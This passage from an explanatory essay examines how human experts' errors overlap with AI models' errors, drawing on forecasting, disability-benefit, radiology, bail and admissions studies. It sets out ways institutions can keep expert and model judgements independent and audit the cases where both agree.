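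The highest correlation between human and model errors comes from forecasting. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a correlation of 0.96 between people's errors and GPT-5's on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 when both predicted the results of 43 social-science experiments. The 0.96 probably exaggerates how far people and the model share mistaken beliefs. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would both be 50 points too low whenever the event happened and 50 points too high whenever it didn't. Their errors would correlate perfectly, even though neither had any opinion about the events.

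### The disability assessments

Experts and models can also read a rule the same way. Disability boards in Poland decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care or assistance because of a limited ability to live independently, and a person found to need it can receive substantial benefits. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave 18 physicians and 17 psychologists ten fictional cases each, describing people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. The experts rated how well each person functioned, from 1 to 5, and then answered the board's question. Seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did the same.

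We would expect raters to grant support more often when they rate people's functioning as worse. Wodziński and colleagues found no significant relationship between these ratings and decisions to grant support, among either the experts or the models, and conclude that the models reproduce the experts' inconsistency.

Physicians and psychologists rated functioning about equally, but physicians granted support in an average of 3.7 cases and psychologists in 5.4. Most physicians took the phrase "basic life needs" in the regulations to mean physical needs and self-care, such as eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists also included communication and relationships. Most of the models defined the phrase as the physicians did and granted support about as often as they did.

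A board that checked its physicians against one of these models would probably find little to question, whereas a psychologist might challenge the narrow definition at once. Whether the physicians are wrong depends on what the benefit is for, but their agreement with the model would make it less likely that anyone asked.

The evidence is better for the shared definition than for the shared inconsistency. Wodziński and colleagues appear to have compared each rater's overall ratings with how often that rater granted support. This comparison can miss consistency within one expert's cases, because an expert could rate everyone generously and still grant support to exactly the people they rated lowest. With so few experts and models, the study could also have missed a real relationship.

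### Why models that learn from people share their mistakes

A model trained on experts' decisions learns the mistakes they share, as in the hotline and knee examples, so its predictions will seldom differ from their judgments in those cases. If radiologists nearly always miss a certain kind of hairline fracture, a model trained on their labels will miss it too. The predictions of a model trained on what later happened to patients are more likely to differ from the radiologists' readings, because a fracture often becomes obvious later even if nobody saw it on the first image.

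A language model learns from text that people wrote, even if it was never trained on a hospital's decisions. Amoei and colleagues point out that medical text can teach a model the same mental shortcuts that mislead doctors. For example, if most written accounts of heart attacks begin with chest pain, a model could rely too heavily on chest pain, as emergency doctors seem to.

Asking several models helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate, and when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how often three copies of a model all misread the same teammate in a cooperative task. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time.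 For the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 11% and 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together 3.4% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% for Opus 5.5.

People's mistakes seem to be more varied than models'. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 social scientists and 25 language models to predict which factors are associated with whether an academic paper discusses racial inequality. Individually, the scientists and the models were about equally accurate, scoring 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pooling each group's predictions raised the scientists' score to 0.58 but the models' only to 0.48. A hospital that wants an independent check may therefore gain more from a second doctor than from a second model.

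### Experts who have seen the model's answer

Experts who use a model can adopt its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers gave only correct suggestions at first to build trust, then deliberately made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the fall might be smaller in a real clinic. Still, if we then compared these radiologists' ratings with the program's, many of its mistakes would look like sound judgements because the experts had agreed with them.

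Experts who see the same output also become less independent of each other. In the children's fracture study, a measure of agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the program. Some of the rise may have occurred because the program helped radiologists find fractures they would have missed, but an analyst could no longer count their answers as independent opinions.

A recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but the algorithm still calculated risk the same way.

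Albright compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the new policy. In these marginal cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions (those without money bail) by 30% to 40%. The estimate is a range because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges can't have learned much from the risk level of these defendants, who were obviously low-risk.

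Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because if a defendant released on the state's advice commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the advice. The results fit this explanation, though the study didn't measure blame directly. Whatever the reason, an analyst comparing judges with the algorithm after 2011 would have found more agreement than before, even though the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Researchers who study overrides, such as those by the bail judges described earlier, are also studying decisions that a recommendation may already have influenced.

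A field experiment in college admissions found much less influence. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a selective American university's past admission decisions. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores, from 1 to 10, differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. When the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

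The contrast with Kentucky is less sharp than it looks. Few applicants were admitted, so a difference of 0.42 percentage points separates admission rates of about 4.0% and 4.4%. The margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 1.1 percentage points, a relative increase of more than a quarter. The two models' scores also differed by only one or two points for 72% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed. Because the officers always saw a score, the experiment can't show how they would have decided without one.

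The university also presented the score as a rough guide to where attention was needed and did not recommend a decision, so the score gave the officers little protection from blame. This may be why they were harder to sway than the judges, but neither study tested that explanation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable change in the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's reports. An institution therefore has to measure how much its own model influences its experts.

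### Retraining on decisions that the model influenced

Liu and colleagues describe how the decisions and outcomes that follow a model's introduction become the historical data for its successors. Suppose doctors working alone would admit 30 of every 100 patients of a certain kind. A model mistakenly recommends admitting all 100, and the doctors admit 60. A new model trained to predict the doctors' decisions will learn that they admit most such patients, so it will recommend admission too. If the hospital had trained it on the doctors' unaided decisions, it would have recommended discharge. Agreement between the doctors and the first model has also risen from 30% to 60%, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign that the model was right.

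The same problem affects tests of accuracy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) asked people to label short quotations, with or without suggestions from a language model. GPT-4 scored only 0.47 out of 1 when the researchers treated labels from people who had seen no suggestions as the correct answers. Measured performance rose significantly when they instead used labels from people who had seen a model's suggestions, although the models had not improved.

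### Keeping the two judgements independent

The simplest safeguard is for experts to record their own view before they see the model's. They can still change their minds, but the analyst uses their first answer for the comparison. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label text in several languages, showed annotators the model's answer only after their initial judgement.

In medicine, having experts answer before they see the model's answer may worsen their final decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to use a language model from the start of each case or only after writing down their own answers. Overall scores were similar, but the doctors who answered first scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance.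 Six of the 43 doctors assigned to answer first didn't always follow the procedure, so a hospital would need software that hides the model's answer until the doctor has entered one.

The model also has to work without seeing the expert's answer. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. According to Amoei and colleagues, it still gave all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Running the model on the case alone avoids this with almost no extra effort.

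Recording experts' views before they see the model's answer doesn't remove what they have already learned from months of using it. An institution can therefore also calculate the model's answer for a random share of cases but show it to nobody until the decision is final. If a model cuts the rate of serious missed diagnoses from 2% to 1%, withholding it from 500 patients a year will mean about five more missed diagnoses. The hospital has to decide whether what it learns justifies that harm. Even the decisions in these cases won't be fully independent of the model if the same doctors use it for all their other patients, so the best evidence may come from decisions made before the hospital began using it.

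The model's errors should overlap less with the experts' if it is trained on different data, such as records from another hospital, or outcomes instead of the experts' decisions. But outcomes may take years to arrive, and another hospital's patients may differ from the local ones. Switching to a model from another company is easier but may reduce the overlap only slightly. Tan and colleagues tested four models from three companies, and the correlations between the models' correct answers were still 0.66 to 0.84. Byun and Wilder instructed a model to reason differently from people, which made the correlation of errors negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task.

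Confirming that errors are independent takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the doctors are wrong together more than, say, 1.2 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. With error rates of 9.5% for the doctors and 7.5% for the model, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

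Institutions can estimate how many mistakes they are missing by checking a random sample of agreements, the cases in which the expert and the model gave the same answer. Suppose the hospital with overlapping errors has 1,000 patients. It reviews all 140 disagreements and finds 120 mistakes by the expert, which suggests an error rate of 12%. It then reviews a random tenth of the 860 agreements and finds 8 in which both were wrong. Each of these represents about ten, so the hospital should add 80 mistakes, which gives the true rate of 20%. This estimate is rough, because the sample could easily have contained as few as 3 shared errors or as many as 13, but it is far better than assuming there were none.

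Researchers often don't check the cases where the experts and the model agree. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 brain scans. Two radiologists and three programs all found no bleeding in 3,517 of them, and only the other 385 were reviewed further. That review found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed and at least one program had caught, but it couldn't find bleeds that all five had missed, because those would be among the 3,517 scans that weren't reviewed. Such bleeds are probably rare, and ruling them out would take a lot of reviewing. If a reviewer checked 300 of the 3,517 scans and found no bleeding, there could still be about 35 missed bleeds among the rest.

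Checking the cases where the expert and the model agree also requires evidence that doesn't depend on the same habits of judgement. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* used laboratory examination of the tumours to check how far each cancer had spread. The radiologists and the program agreed on 35 cases, and two of the radiologists' eight errors were among them. Another radiologist looking at the same scans might well have made the same two mistakes.
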